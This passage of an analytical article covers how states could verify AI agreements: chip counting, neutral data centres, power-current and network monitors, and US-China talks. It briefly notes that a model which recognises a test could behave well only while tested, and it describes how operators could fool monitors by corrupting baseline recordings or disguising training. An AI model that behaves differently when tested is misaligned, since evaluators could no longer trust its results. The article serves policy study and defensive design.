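| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
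| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One plan for data centres has three steps. While a state trains or runs a model, equipment at its data centre produces short codes that identify the data and software used. The state later takes the data and software to a neutral data centre, which the parties have built and guard together, and the codes confirm that neither has changed. Agreed tests then run there, and only the results leave the centre.

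The codes could come from confidential computing features that some chips already have, or from new equipment on the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They have no firm estimate of the network scheme's cost or difficulty at full scale. The five years in the table are counted from when states begin a serious effort, not from when the report came out.

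Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access, which they argue can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras to check whether any are removed. They could also require operators to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text, but too slow for the group to work efficiently with others on a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the site but wouldn't have to see any code.

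Both reports favour chip tracking and data centres that all parties trust, and both express doubt that new security features inside chips will be ready soon. Scher and Thiergart think that one kind of secure monitoring device could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing, but that most of the methods they describe need years of research.

The studies differ mainly on what states could verify at short notice. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, while Harack and colleagues think that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today. Much of this difference comes from their assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would have inspectors enter data centres, whereas Harack and colleagues look for methods that would also work where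 a state is doing secret military work.

Scher and Thiergart are persuasive about counting chips, which requires little more than people, cameras and permission. Verifying what the chips computed is much harder, partly because it requires trusted computers to repeat the work, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge the difficulty. An agreement made next year could therefore probably limit how many chips each state had at declared sites, but it would rely heavily on states' own reports of how they used them.

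The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors overlap. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

### Borrowing from nuclear and chemical inspections

An AI inspectorate could copy several practices from the IAEA. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering, and visits during construction to check that a data centre has no hidden rooms. Inspectors could also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material.

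Random sampling would make it practical to check a country's register of chips. Suppose a country has registered 2 million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them to an unlisted site. If inspectors chose about 600 chips from the register at random and asked to see each one, they would have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. But chips that a country made in secret, smuggled in or bought before the agreement might never appear on the register.

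Inspectors would therefore need a way to visit suspected undeclared data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections are an obvious model, but a discouraging one, because no party has ever requested such an inspection. Managed access would be easier to apply to data centres, because inspectors could count chips without knowing what the chips were doing.

Baker and colleagues leave open who would carry out the inspections. Two rival states could inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did, or they could use an international body. That body would need staff who understand frontier AI and don't all come from the companies it inspects.

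Computing is harder to check after the fact than nuclear material. Plutonium missing from the accounts still exists somewhere, and inspectors may find it years later, whereas a missing hour of computing may leave behind only a file. IAEA inspectors can measure a plant's stock, leave, and measure it again six months later. AI inspectors would need trustworthy records for the whole six months, so they would depend much more on equipment that works while they are away.

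### Copying, efficiency and secrets

The use of a model is much harder to control than its training, because a state can copy the finished model's weights onto portable drives and run them wherever it has enough chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. This could work for a new model that has never left the data centre, but not for one that has already been stolen or published.

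A few copies of a model may do a lot of harm with very little computing power. Baker and colleagues concede that sensors and staff interviews would probably miss such small-scale use. Only network taps or on-chip features might detect it, and both face some of the hardest engineering problems.

Any fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year (an invented rate), a model that once took 100 units would take 12.5 after three years. The 11 units that inspectors could miss in the worked example could then do as much as 88 units did at the start. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under inspection.

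Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't permanently stop a particular AI ability from spreading. They see it as a way of overseeing the most advanced models, so that governments understand new dangers and have time to build defences before the same abilities become cheap. This aim is sensible but limited, because a delay is much less useful against dangers for which no defence exists.

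Tests of a model raise a different problem, because both sides have secrets to protect. The state fears that inspectors will steal the model, and the inspectors fear that a state that knows the questions in advance will train the model to pass. With confidential computing or a neutral data centre, inspectors could test the model without either side seeing the other's material, and the test would reveal only a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing for safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. But the partners had little reason to attack each other's systems, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a capable state.

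Secure testing would not improve the tests themselves. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of evaluations is still in its early stages, and a model that recognises a test could behave just as well in a neutral data centre as in a company's own. Inspectors would also find limits on dangerous abilities harder to check than limits on chips or computing, which are fairly definite quantities. Even the developer, with full access, may not understand a model's abilities.

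### Prototypes

Researchers have begun to test the sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of the declared work (answering requests and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. It learned without examples of forbidden training, so inspectors wouldn't have to predict every way of cheating.

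Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training within the declared work. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It also recognised training under each of five disguises at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip but poor for a large data centre. If each of 20,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 50,000 a day. The rate rests on a single alarm, though, which is too little evidence to make it reliable. Inspectors could also ignore alarms from isolated chips, because a large training run needs thousands of chips at once, but a test on one chip can't establish how well this would work. The test also used a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

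The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of the recordings, the monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, so inspectors would notice the problem. But if the operator tampered with the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors could expose some, but not all, of these failures by running known training and checking that the alarm went off. The first recording session would therefore be like a baseline declaration, and a dishonest state would have a strong reason to corrupt it.

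Two other experiments in 2026 used labelled examples to teach programs to distinguish AI training from other work. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp reported identifying training from a chip's current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reported 98 per cent across nine types of chip using the chips' own readings. Both programs worked against most disguises but did much worse against some that were not in their examples, with detection falling to 43 per cent in one case.

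Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on the connections between a data centre and the outside world. It would send inspectors fingerprints of all the data passing through, and they could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

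This device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over a monitored cable, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive, and the design doesn't cover hidden data centres. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is very little compared with the price of a large data centre, so cost is a poor reason not to build the demonstration device.

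None of these studies shows how a determined state would respond. Kimpson chose the disguises and didn't let the operator adjust them after seeing what the monitor caught. A state could buy the same sensors, practise for years and use only the methods that worked. The fairest test would give the equipment to a well-funded team of attackers and pay them for every training run they hid. If they failed, that would be encouraging, but a large intelligence agency might still know tricks they didn't.

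### Would states consent?

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but their announced plans do not include inspections. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

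Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims are useful, and fairly easy to accept because neither country has to show the other its data centres. Either state could still hide an embarrassing incident, and the other would learn of it only by its own means.

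At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements after the talks included this agreement.

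A promise to keep a human in military decisions would be among the hardest to verify. Inspectors would have to look inside military command systems, and even then a commander who approved every machine recommendation within seconds would count as a human in the decision. Limits on large civilian data centres would be much easier to check, but Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

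Chip policy could help or hinder verification. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make it easier, because fewer governments have to agree if only a few have large numbers of AI chips. But Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, while it tried to build its own. If China relies on its own chips, American inspectors will have no Nvidia sales records to compare with its declarations and little reason to trust security features that a Chinese company designed. Inspectors would then rely more on outside sensors and would need new reference recordings for each type of chip.

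Rival governments might also refuse inspections that would benefit both, because of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from military equipment so that later visits would reveal less. The United States and China could cheaply test each other's willingness to accept inspections if each let the other count the chips at one of its civilian data centres. They would learn little about secret computing, but each government would have to decide what it was prepared to show, which engineering studies cannot determine.
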